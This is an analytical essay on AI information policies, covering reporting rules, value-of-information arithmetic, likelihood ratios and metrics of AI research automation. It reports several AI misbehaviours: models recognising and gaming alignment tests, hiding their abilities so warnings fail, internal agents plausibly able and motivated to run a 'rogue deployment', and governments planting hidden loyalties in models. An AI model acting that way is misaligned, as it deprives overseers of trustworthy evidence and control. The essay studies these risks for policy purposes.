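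One compromise is for companies to send their figures to an independent body that publishes only an industry average. Cotra doubts this would protect them, because there are so few leading companies that outsiders could guess whose figures were whose. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton describe another option, in which a government agency would collect the information in confidence, as a central bank does when it assesses risks to the financial system. Cotra agrees that this would be better than nothing.

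A central bank has good reason to keep one bank's troubles secret, because publicity could start a run that destroys the bank. Publicity about an AI company's rapid progress might likewise start a race. But bank supervisors know roughly what to look for and can act on what they find, while an AI agency might be able to do neither. Cotra's case therefore seems strongest for broad measures of progress, which need many interpreters, and weakest for a flaw in a particular safeguard, which only a few people need to know about.

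Secret reporting may also give one government too much power. In Take-Off, an administration that alone knew what the leading systems could do might use them against foreign rivals or its own citizens. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* warns that a government could quietly order companies to build political bias or hidden loyalties into their models. There is no evidence of abuse yet, but *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported in July that technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the US government disclosed as it began to influence the release of frontier models. Sending reports to several bodies, including some outside the executive branch, would make misuse harder.

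Keeping research secret may also protect less than it appears to. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if nearly all research were public, and 47% if it were done at secure sites that researchers could leave. Governments could reduce this to about 14% only by confining the researchers as well. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts, but the reasoning is sound because researchers can leave with good ideas in their heads.

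### Which harms defeat the claim

Lawmakers have reason to design information policies carefully, because the policies can impose compliance costs, help attackers and lead firms to avoid testing. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, keep technical details confidential and make testing compulsory, and still learn most of what they wanted to know. Some harm will remain, but the policies' direct benefits could outweigh it.

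A strategy of learning first and restricting later is not robust across scenarios, because in Take-Off the delay may use up the only time in which a restriction could have worked. This objection does not apply to a reporting law that a government adopts alongside restrictions, or when no restriction had any chance of passing. Supporters of information policies often treat the strategy and the law as the same thing.

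False reassurance is a more serious problem for evaluations, because a finding of no danger is least reliable in the scenario where a mistake would be worst. One way to limit the harm is to tighten the rules after a bad result but never loosen them after a good one. The public could still grow complacent, and developers would complain that they had nothing to gain from passing. Without some limit of this kind, though, evaluations are not robust across scenarios.

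Publicity and secrecy can also both do harm in Take-Off, because publicity may speed up a race and secrecy may empower a government that nobody can check. Publishing broad measures while restricting the details reduces both dangers but does not remove either.

Of the information policies, incident reporting seems the least likely to do harm. A report of an accident may cause a false alarm, but it is unlikely to reassure anyone, and it usually reveals less about a company's research than figures on its computing power would. But an empty register can mislead people if companies are hiding their accidents. LawAI argues for compulsory reporting of serious incidents partly because companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose them.

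## What information is worth when the power to act is uncertain

Many disagreements about information policies are about how likely a takeoff is, how often a warning would be right, and how likely a government is to be able to act on it in time. Decision theory can combine these quantities using the value of information, a concept that Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, formalised in 1966. The value of information is the expected result of choosing after seeing a signal, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. A signal is any observation that is more likely in one scenario than in another, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves.

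Information is worth nothing to a decision-maker if the same choice would be best whatever the information turned out to be. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, use the example of a policy that halves air pollution from transport. Their model estimates that it would prevent between 118 and 806 strokes a year. Suppose a government would adopt the policy if it expected at least 50 fewer strokes a year. More research could narrow the range but would almost certainly not change the decision, so it would be worth next to nothing. If the government's threshold were 400, the same research could be worth a great deal.

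### A government that must restrict or permit

Suppose a government must either restrict or permit AI development. It puts the chance of a rapid world at 0.3 and a slow one at 0.7. The figures below are invented and represent everything society loses, in arbitrary units.

| Choice | Cost in the rapid world | Cost in the slow world | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 20 | 30 | 27 |
| Permit | 100 | 0 | 30 |
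| Follow a signal that is right 80% of the time | 36 | 6 | 15 |
| Follow a perfect signal | 20 | 0 | 6 |

Without a signal, the average loss is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 27 from restricting and 0.3 × 100 = 30 from permitting. The government should therefore restrict, although the difference is small.

Suppose it receives a signal that is right 80% of the time in either world, and it restricts only if the signal points to the rapid one. In the rapid world it restricts 80% of the time and permits 20% of the time, at an average cost of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36. In the slow world it restricts needlessly 20% of the time, at an average cost of 6. Its overall average cost is 0.3 × 36 + 0.7 × 6 = 15, so the signal is worth 27 − 15 = 12. A perfect signal would cut the average cost to 6 and be worth 21.

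If the signal is right with probability *a*, following it costs 51 − 45*a* on average, so its value is

27 − (51 − 45*a*) = 45*a* − 24.

This falls to zero when *a* is about 53%. A government with a worse signal should ignore it and restrict. The required accuracy is low because the government was already nearly undecided. Restricting is the better choice as long as the chance of a rapid world is above about 27%, and even a weak signal can move an estimate of 30% below that.

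The signal lowers the average loss, but it does not lower the loss in both worlds. A government that would otherwise have restricted does worse in the rapid world (36 instead of 20), because it sometimes fails to detect the takeoff. A government that would otherwise have permitted does slightly worse in the slow world (6 instead of 0). So acting on an imperfect signal is not robust in the strict sense, even when the signal is free and the government has every power it needs.

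People who are confident about the future have less use for the signal. With these payoffs, a signal that is right 80% of the time is useful only to people who put the chance of a rapid world between about 9% and 60%. Someone who puts it at 90% would still restrict after a signal pointing to the slow world, and someone who puts it at 2% would still permit after a signal pointing to the rapid one. The most committed members of both camps may therefore support information policies mainly for their direct benefits, or to persuade everyone else.

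Other kinds of information could be useful to someone who has already decided to restrict AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how far AI development falls behind schedule. The regulator has to write its rules before it knows how much protection a month of safety research will provide. In one version of the plan, an AI company first devotes all its computing power to safety and then resumes development. If safety research is only just productive enough for this to work, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, it could reduce that loss to as little as 4.1% with a plan of this kind. These figures rest on guesses about risks that nobody has measured,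 but they illustrate how evidence can reduce the losses from a restriction even if it doesn't change anyone's mind about whether to have one.

### Adding the power to act

So far the government has been free to choose whether to restrict AI. Suppose instead that no law lets it do so and the legislature will not pass one. The government then permits AI regardless of what the signal indicates.

| Average cost | No signal | 80% signal |
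|---|---|---|
| The government can only permit | 30 | 30 |
| The government can also restrict | 27 | 15 |

Compared with the top-left cell, the signal alone is worth 0 and the lever alone is worth 3, but the two together are worth 15. Economists would call the signal and the lever complements, because having one makes the other more valuable. This is the strongest reason to take the objection about levers seriously. It also gives people who want levers a reason to support information policies, since a government that can restrict AI but has no signal gains little from that power.

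Health economists have met the same problem with medical research, which helps nobody if doctors do not change what they prescribe. Heggie, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, point out that traditional calculations of the value of information assume that findings are implemented fully and immediately. They trace the usual correction to Fenwick and colleagues, who compared four situations in which information and implementation are each either perfect or at their current level. Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues (2020), in *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation*, distinguish between losses caused by slow, low and delayed uptake.

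Delay matters for AI too. Let *L* be the chance that restriction is available and *T* the chance that the signal arrives before the government has to choose. If these are independent of each other and of which world it is, the value of the signal is

*L* × *T* × (45*a* − 24).

With an 80% signal and *L* = *T* = 0.5, this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 12 = 3. A reporting programme that cost 4 would be well worth its cost to a government that was sure it could act in time, but not to this one, unless the programme had other benefits. Making the signal perfect would raise its value from 3 to 5.25. Making restriction certain to be available, or the signal certain to arrive in time, would raise it to 6. This government would therefore gain more from either of those two changes than from better tests.

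The formula assumes that a government with no signal by the deadline will restrict, since that was its best choice without a signal. Real governments may instead take silence as good news. Suppose restriction is certainly available, but the government permits until it hears an alarm, and half of the correct alarms in the rapid world come too late. It then restricts in time in only 40% of rapid worlds. If it also gets a false alarm in 20% of slow worlds, its average cost is 24.6, so the alarm is worth 2.4 instead of the 6 the formula gives. If timely alarms came in fewer than 30% of rapid worlds, the government would do better to restrict at once than to wait. This is roughly MIRI's argument for a halt, which doesn't require certainty about a takeoff but does require restriction to work about as well as the table assumes.

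The power to act may also depend on the information. Heggie and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that research has no effect on implementation, and the Toxics Release Inventory helped American regulators get the stricter rules they had long wanted. Suppose restriction has a 25% chance of being politically possible, and a public alarm raises this to 75%. If the alarm is right 80% of the time and always comes early enough, it is worth 10.5, but it would be worth only 3 if the chance stayed at 25%. Someone who expects disclosure to make action more feasible can therefore reasonably value it several times as highly as someone who does not.

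A government can also lose the power to act while it waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that nobody can scale back once a firm has expanded it. People learn about its dangers by using it and by waiting. The regulator caps how far the firm may expand in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result for society, whatever the firm privately learns and however little it cares about harm to others. This is partly because limiting expansion now preserves the option of stopping later. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the cap, so it does not need to bind itself in advance, as it would with an if-then commitment. But the model assumes that the regulator can enforce a cap, a power many governments lack.

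In the invented example, a government with *L* = 1 and *T* = 0.5 could double the value of an 80% signal, from 6 to 12, by slowing development until the signal arrived. A temporary limit would be worthwhile if its downsides came to less than the 6 gained.

### Choosing without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the figure of 0.3 and the average costs that depend on it. One alternative is to compare regrets. The regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the best choice for the scenario that occurs. A cautious government picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

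| Choice | Regret in the rapid world | Regret in the slow world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Permit | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Follow the 80% signal | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| Permit because there is no lever | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The figures for the signal are averages within each world. In the rapid world, for example, the government misses the takeoff 20% of the time and has a regret of 80 when it does, for an average of 16. Following the signal is the best option in the table, and showing this doesn't require an estimate of the chance of a takeoff. The last row measures regret against the restriction that a government with more power would have chosen, and the signal does not reduce that regret.

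This approach requires a more accurate signal. Its largest regret, 80 × (1 − *a*), is below the 30 for restricting only if the signal is right more than 62.5% of the time, compared with 53% before. It also replaces a probability about the future with one about the signal, and the accuracy of a warning about an unprecedented event may be just as hard to estimate. Someone who refused to estimate that either would have to count a missed takeoff at its full regret of 80, and would then choose to restrict. This result is awkward for people who reject probabilities because they distrust arguments for restriction, although different losses could reverse it.

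### When other people respond to the information

One source of information is at least as informative as another if someone who had the first could imitate the second by adding random errors. In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell proved that a rational person deciding alone, whatever their aims, does at least as well on average with the first source as with the second. Any source is at least as informative as none, so free information cannot hurt such a person on average, because they can always ignore it.

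The decision-maker has to know how reliable the signal is. If AI systems hid their abilities so well that the alarm sounded in only 10% of rapid worlds, a government that still trusted it would face an average loss of 31.8, which is worse than the loss of 27 from restricting without any alarm. Critics of evaluations fear this kind of false reassurance.

The result can also fail when other people react to the same information. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy one of their fields, but not which one. They can agree to share the surviving crop. If a forecaster announces whose field will flood before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share and the other is ruined. Before the announcement, both farmers would have paid the forecaster to keep quiet. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, proved a result of this kind for a community whose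 members can trade their crops but cannot change what they grow. *The Two Faces of Information* finds that public information can do harm for a similar reason, even when it is free and precise.

AI companies could face the farmers' problem. Each might accept a joint limit on development while none knows who is ahead, but if a disclosure revealed the leader, that company might refuse. Hirshleifer's result weakens when people can use the information to produce something better, as when farmers who learn of a coming drought plant a different crop. A government that can change its AI policy can benefit from information in this way, while one that can't is closer to the farmers who can only trade.

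Hirshleifer also explains why people with opposite beliefs might agree to spend too much on finding out who is right. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run and knowing the fastest horse is worth only $5 to society. If several owners each expect to make $90 because they are sure their own horse will win, they will agree to pay for the race together. Both AI camps expect the evidence to prove them right. Their agreement on information policies may therefore partly reflect their confidence, which makes it weaker evidence that the policies are worth their cost. An undecided legislature could still learn something useful from the information these policies produce.

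In a race to build a dangerous technology, information can make the competitors either safer or more reckless. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each decide how much to invest in safety. More safety reduces the chance of a disaster that would harm both, but makes a state less likely to win. The states compete less if they learn that one is far ahead, but cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Ignorance of a rival's weakness can also drive a race. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

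Which effect is larger depends on how reliably a small lead wins. In the model, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning when this "decisiveness" is 1 and a 98% chance when it is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness is high, making capabilities public is more dangerous than letting each state know only its own, and that otherwise it is safer. An earlier model, *Racing to the precipice*, found that information increases the danger, but it assumed that the state or team with the best performance always wins. If AI can speed up its own development, a small lead may well be decisive, which makes publishing figures on capabilities more dangerous during a rapid takeoff. If AI is a normal technology, publishing them is more likely to calm the competition.

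Even governments that are not rivals can be worse off with better information if they learn by watching one another. Sato and Shimizu (2025), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, study people who decide in turn, each seeing a private signal and the earlier decisions. A more informative signal can make early decisions reveal less, which leaves later people worse off. The problem disappears if everyone can also see the earlier signals. This favours sharing the test results behind a decision to restrict or permit a model, as well as the decision itself.

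This does not mean that information usually does harm when several parties are involved. *Positive value of information in games* shows that more information benefits every player in games where a single outcome is best for all of them. That condition nearly holds for companies that want to fix a flaw they all share, but not for companies racing to automate research.

### What each side disputes

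An information policy also has direct benefits, *D*, such as a hospital's chance to stop using a faulty tool. It has costs, *K*, which include paperwork and any help it gives to rivals or attackers. In the invented example its total value is

*D* − *K* + *L* × *T* × (45*a* − 24).

The numbers 45 and 24 depend on the assumed costs and the assumed 0.3 chance of a rapid world, and would change if those assumptions did.

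| Who | What they dispute |
|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Whether anyone can estimate the chance of a rapid world; they also think restrictions do more harm than their supporters admit |
| MIRI | The chance of a rapid world, which it puts much higher; *T*, because a disaster may come without warning; and *a*, because models may hide their abilities |
| Fox | *L*, because openness alone does not give anyone the power to impose a penalty |
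| Karnofsky | Whether *L* and *T* are fixed, since agreeing on a response in advance could raise both |
| Casper and colleagues | Whether waiting is harmless, since it could reduce *L*; they expect rules that produce evidence to raise *a* |
| Cotra | Whether confidential reporting is enough, since publication would bring in more experts (*a*) and more public pressure (*L*) |
| Bommasani, Singer and colleagues | *K*, which they expect to be small compared with the benefits |

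Because *L*, *T* and *a* are multiplied together, people who agree about the chance of a takeoff can still disagree widely about the value of a warning. With an 80% signal, someone who puts *L* and *T* at 0.9 would value it at about 9.7, and someone who puts both at 0.2 would value it at about 0.5. Direct benefits are not multiplied by these factors, so a reporting law can be worth having even if *L* is zero. Test accuracy and the powers in existing laws are easier to check than the chance of a takeoff, because evaluators have a record of past predictions and legislatures have already written some of the laws.

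## Whether reports, tests and metrics can tell the scenarios apart

The likelihood ratio measures how well a signal separates two scenarios. For the two camps, it is the probability of an observation if a rapid takeoff is coming, divided by its probability if AI is a normal technology. Bayes' theorem then gives

new odds of a takeoff = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The 80% signal in the earlier example has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 when it points to the rapid world. If a government initially put the chance of a takeoff at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, this signal would raise the odds to 12 to 7, a chance of about 63%. Even a dramatic observation would leave the estimate at 30% if its ratio were 1.

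### Benchmarks that both camps expect AI to pass

Rising benchmark scores have a ratio close to 1. In the joint essay in Asterisk, both camps expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Suppose the rapid-takeoff camp put the chance of this at 95% and the normal-technology camp at 90%. The ratio is then about 1.06, and a government that had put the chance of a rapid takeoff at 30% would raise it to 31%. Adding more benchmarks would not help much, because their scores tend to rise together. Stagnant scores would change the estimate more. The two camps would have given them chances of 5% and 10%, a ratio of 0.5, so the government's estimate would fall from 30% to about 18%.

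The camps also disagree about what a high benchmark score means. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing benchmarks are poor measures of the work they are supposed to represent. They get some support from an entry in METR's *Notes*, which reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed a popular coding benchmark's tests. The *AI 2027* side accepts that scores and usefulness differ but thinks the gap is smaller. It regards some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

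The speed of improvement might separate the views better than the scores do, but the result depends on the measure. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Progress was steady on the fourth, which comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

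METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, but nobody knows what length would show that AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used these measurements to predict when AI could do this, but came to see large problems with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

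### Metrics from inside AI companies

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics of AI research automation. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily work and four from data on how a company is organised. Together they track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people still understand and control the process.

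Chan and colleagues do not sort their metrics by camp, but the two views imply different paths for at least five of them.

| Metric | If a takeoff is close | If AI is a normal technology | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Falls faster and faster as AI finds improvements | Falls at a fairly steady rate | Larger training runs or better data |
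| How researchers spend their time | They move from writing code to directing AI, and then have little left to direct | They move to directing and checking AI, and stay busy | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers | Eventually falls while progress speeds up | Holds steady or grows, because people remain the bottleneck | Funding and the job market |
| Computing power for AI agents used inside the company | Grows much faster than the share serving customers | Grows roughly in line with use by customers | Changes in demand or efficiency |
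| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Managers adopt AI recommendations with few changes | AI supplies analysis and people decide | Staff who understate AI's role |

The early stages look alike in several rows of the table. On both views, researchers write less code and spend more time directing AI. The number of researchers could even rise before a takeoff, because people become more valuable while only they can do the remaining work. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking computing costs as a share of research spending. Companies could calculate this share easily, but bigger training runs would raise it on either view.

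The measured level of automation makes it hard to see how much the remaining human work limits speed. Suppose a research project once took people 100 hours, and AI now does all but 10 of them almost instantly. The project runs about ten times as fast. Automating the last 10 hours would raise the measured level of automation only from 90% to 100%, but it would remove the human limit on speed. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem and add that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, which record automation that has already happened.

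Companies would collect most of the figures themselves and might understate them if they feared government intervention. The more revealing metrics also tend to be more sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate the data on computing power and major decisions as highly sensitive, and suggest that governments collect this data confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals.

Cotra proposes a simpler measure, the share of "pull requests" that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which somebody usually reviews before it is accepted. Mogensen and Stockton report that she would rather know this share than how much of the code AI wrote. It is a better indicator because the two camps can agree that AI will write nearly all code but disagree about whether people will stop checking it. It could still mislead, because a company might let AI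 approve thousands of trivial changes and keep people in charge of the important ones. Cotra also wants to know how much authority over higher-level decisions companies give to AI.

Even a very high share would not convince Narayanan. Writing about a chart of automation at Anthropic, he argued that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that several further steps separate automated tasks from faster progress, self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Many software teams that already have AI write almost all their code ship products moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in AI research, where people would do whatever is too hard to specify as a task.

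Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output shows how hard these steps are to measure. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) used standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. One reply describes a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

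### Productivity trials and expert forecasts

Randomised trials avoid some of these arguments by comparing the same kind of work with and without AI. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

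That result applies to tools that are long out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Programmers from the first study were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back tasks they expected it to help with, so the trial probably understated the benefit. Such trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, and METR announced in February 2026 that it would change the design.

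Neither trial separates the camps well. Narayanan accepts that AI makes individual researchers more productive but doubts that this speeds up science as a whole, partly because people who use the same models may converge on the same ideas. The first trial's most lasting lesson is that accurate self-reports are hard to get. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys, the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

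Forecasts can show in advance which observations would be informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and successful forecasters to predict developments over the next six months, year and five years. The questions include whether companies will report hiring fewer people because of AI and whether AI will be able to plan a real-world event. If one group gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 10%, the event happening would favor the first group's view by a likelihood ratio of 6, and neither group can revise that figure afterwards. Cotra values the panel because people explain the worldview behind each prediction and can later check who was right.

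It is hard to find events that the camps disagree about and that would happen soon enough to matter. Before writing the Asterisk essay, some members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

### Reports and tests that can mislead

Incident databases that rely on news stories are weak evidence about which scenario is coming, because the number of stories would rise in either one as more people used AI and more journalists wrote about it. The share of serious incidents in which an AI system acted against its operator's wishes would be a better indicator, but measuring it requires someone to investigate the causes, which journalists may not do.

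Tests of a model's behaviour have become less reliable as models have learned to recognise them. In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A pass on a test that models recognise is about as likely in one scenario as in another (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and evaluators may not know how close the ratio is.

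Companies can also keep their best models to themselves. They usually announce test scores when they release a product, so outsiders could miss a takeoff that began with an unreleased model. Cotra suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders gained considerably more access during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and private information about how their staff used them for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, which is that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

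This finding is important for safety but does little to distinguish the two futures, because both camps in the Asterisk essay expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests would not detect.

The companies have since made some of this access more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

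These arrangements address the problem of hidden models better than any public test can, but they are voluntary, and assessors may be unable to share what they learn. In its November report on Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Because of the redactions, outsiders could not try to interpret this evidence themselves.

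METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a standard set of questions for such work. Assessors would examine whether training might be suppressing signs of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much faster capabilities are growing because of automation. The last question would help most to tell the scenarios apart.

### The forecast about new science

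In November 2025, the two camps jointly forecast in Asterisk that the world would probably look much the same in early 2029, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* camp agreed "only barely".

AI produced major mathematical results within a year. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, one of its internal models found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with no human input. The hypothesis held that a basic problem in logic takes exponentially long to solve, and much of computer science had relied on it. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

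If mathematics counts as science, this part of the forecast failed more than two years early. Both camps were wrong, but not necessarily to the same degree, so the discovery could still favour one of them. Suppose *AI 2027* had given such a discovery a 40% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 5%. The likelihood ratio would be 8, which would raise a government's probability for the *AI 2027* view from 30% to about 77%.

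Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics is a special case. They expect the need for real-world feedback to slow AI down, but a computer can check a proof without that feedback. If they would have given a proof of this kind a 30% chance, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and the government's estimate moves only to 36%. The reply is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the forecast had made an exception for mathematics. The rest of the forecast, about jobs and daily life, has not failed.

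The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have since changed their estimates considerably. In April 2025 their median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2028 to 2031. By the time of the joint essay, they ranged from 2030 to 2035. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported only slightly shorter timelines, but in November they moved their forecast for fully automated AI research forward to 2027. They named METR's report on Anthropic, not the proofs, as the largest single influence.

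Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have announced a comparable change. In July 2026, before these two results, Narayanan said that no milestone a company reached in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. On that view, even an impressive proof is little evidence of how quickly AI will change the economy.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which reports how well successive OpenAI models predict text that was not in their training data. Companies usually keep this measure of progress private. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety standards outweighed this.

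Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*).

A lower loss means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

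In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had measured for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The sharp bend is what we would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but it has other possible explanations. A LessWrong user argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the results of two years of ordinary human research then arrived together in a model from about March 2026. If two years of delayed progress and six months of new progress all reached OpenAI's models within six months, the loss would fall five times as fast as the underlying research advanced. The change would look even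 larger when compared with the delayed years, when little of the progress was visible.

If OpenAI was catching up, the decline should slow in 2027 once it has used its backlog, but if AI is driving the research, the decline should continue or steepen. The next year of figures could therefore be much more informative than the bend itself, provided OpenAI keeps publishing them.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes further problems. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small. Models also tokenize text differently, which can change the score. Mowshowitz still doubts that the whole pattern is an error, and the disclosure made him more confident that progress is accelerating.

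A model's capabilities also depend on more than pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 models had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the loss figures alone show little progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes more modestly that pretraining still has room to improve, which people in either camp could accept.

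### Who changed their forecasts

Lifland and colleagues made the largest published forecast revision on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic and twelve days before OpenAI disclosed the loss figures.

According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks on that investigation. It estimated that Anthropic's combined score on a set of tests rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. The rate increased by a factor of about 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the factor ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It did not think faster growth in computing power could explain the change, but Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence.

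This report is more relevant to the dispute than figures on code, because it concerns whether progress itself has sped up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. She had earlier expected AI to outperform the best experts at all computer-based work by the early 2030s.

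In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain from extra research labour, but the shortage could still become a problem later.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson from other company data. It compared the length of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google with the lengths implied by popular extrapolations. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those from the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times the same figures. Naam also found that the gap was growing. The article appeared the day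 before OpenAI published its losses, so it does not respond to them, but better text prediction would not by itself close a gap between tests and real work.

### Why shared evidence may not settle the dispute

Two people can agree on the strength of a piece of evidence and still disagree just as much about how probable a scenario is. Suppose one puts the chance of a takeoff at 80% and the other at 5%, and both accept that an observation has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of a takeoff. The first moves to 94% and the second to 17%, so the gap grows from 75 percentage points to 77. Several more observations of that strength would be needed to bring their estimates close together.

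In practice they often disagree about the ratio too. Someone who thinks a backlog of research explains OpenAI's curve almost as well as automation does might put the ratio at 1.2, and would move from 5% to only 6%. Such a small update can be reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor have also discounted evidence that seemed to favour them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood that view. Their thesis is about how society adopts AI, so the strength or weakness of a single model is little evidence either way.

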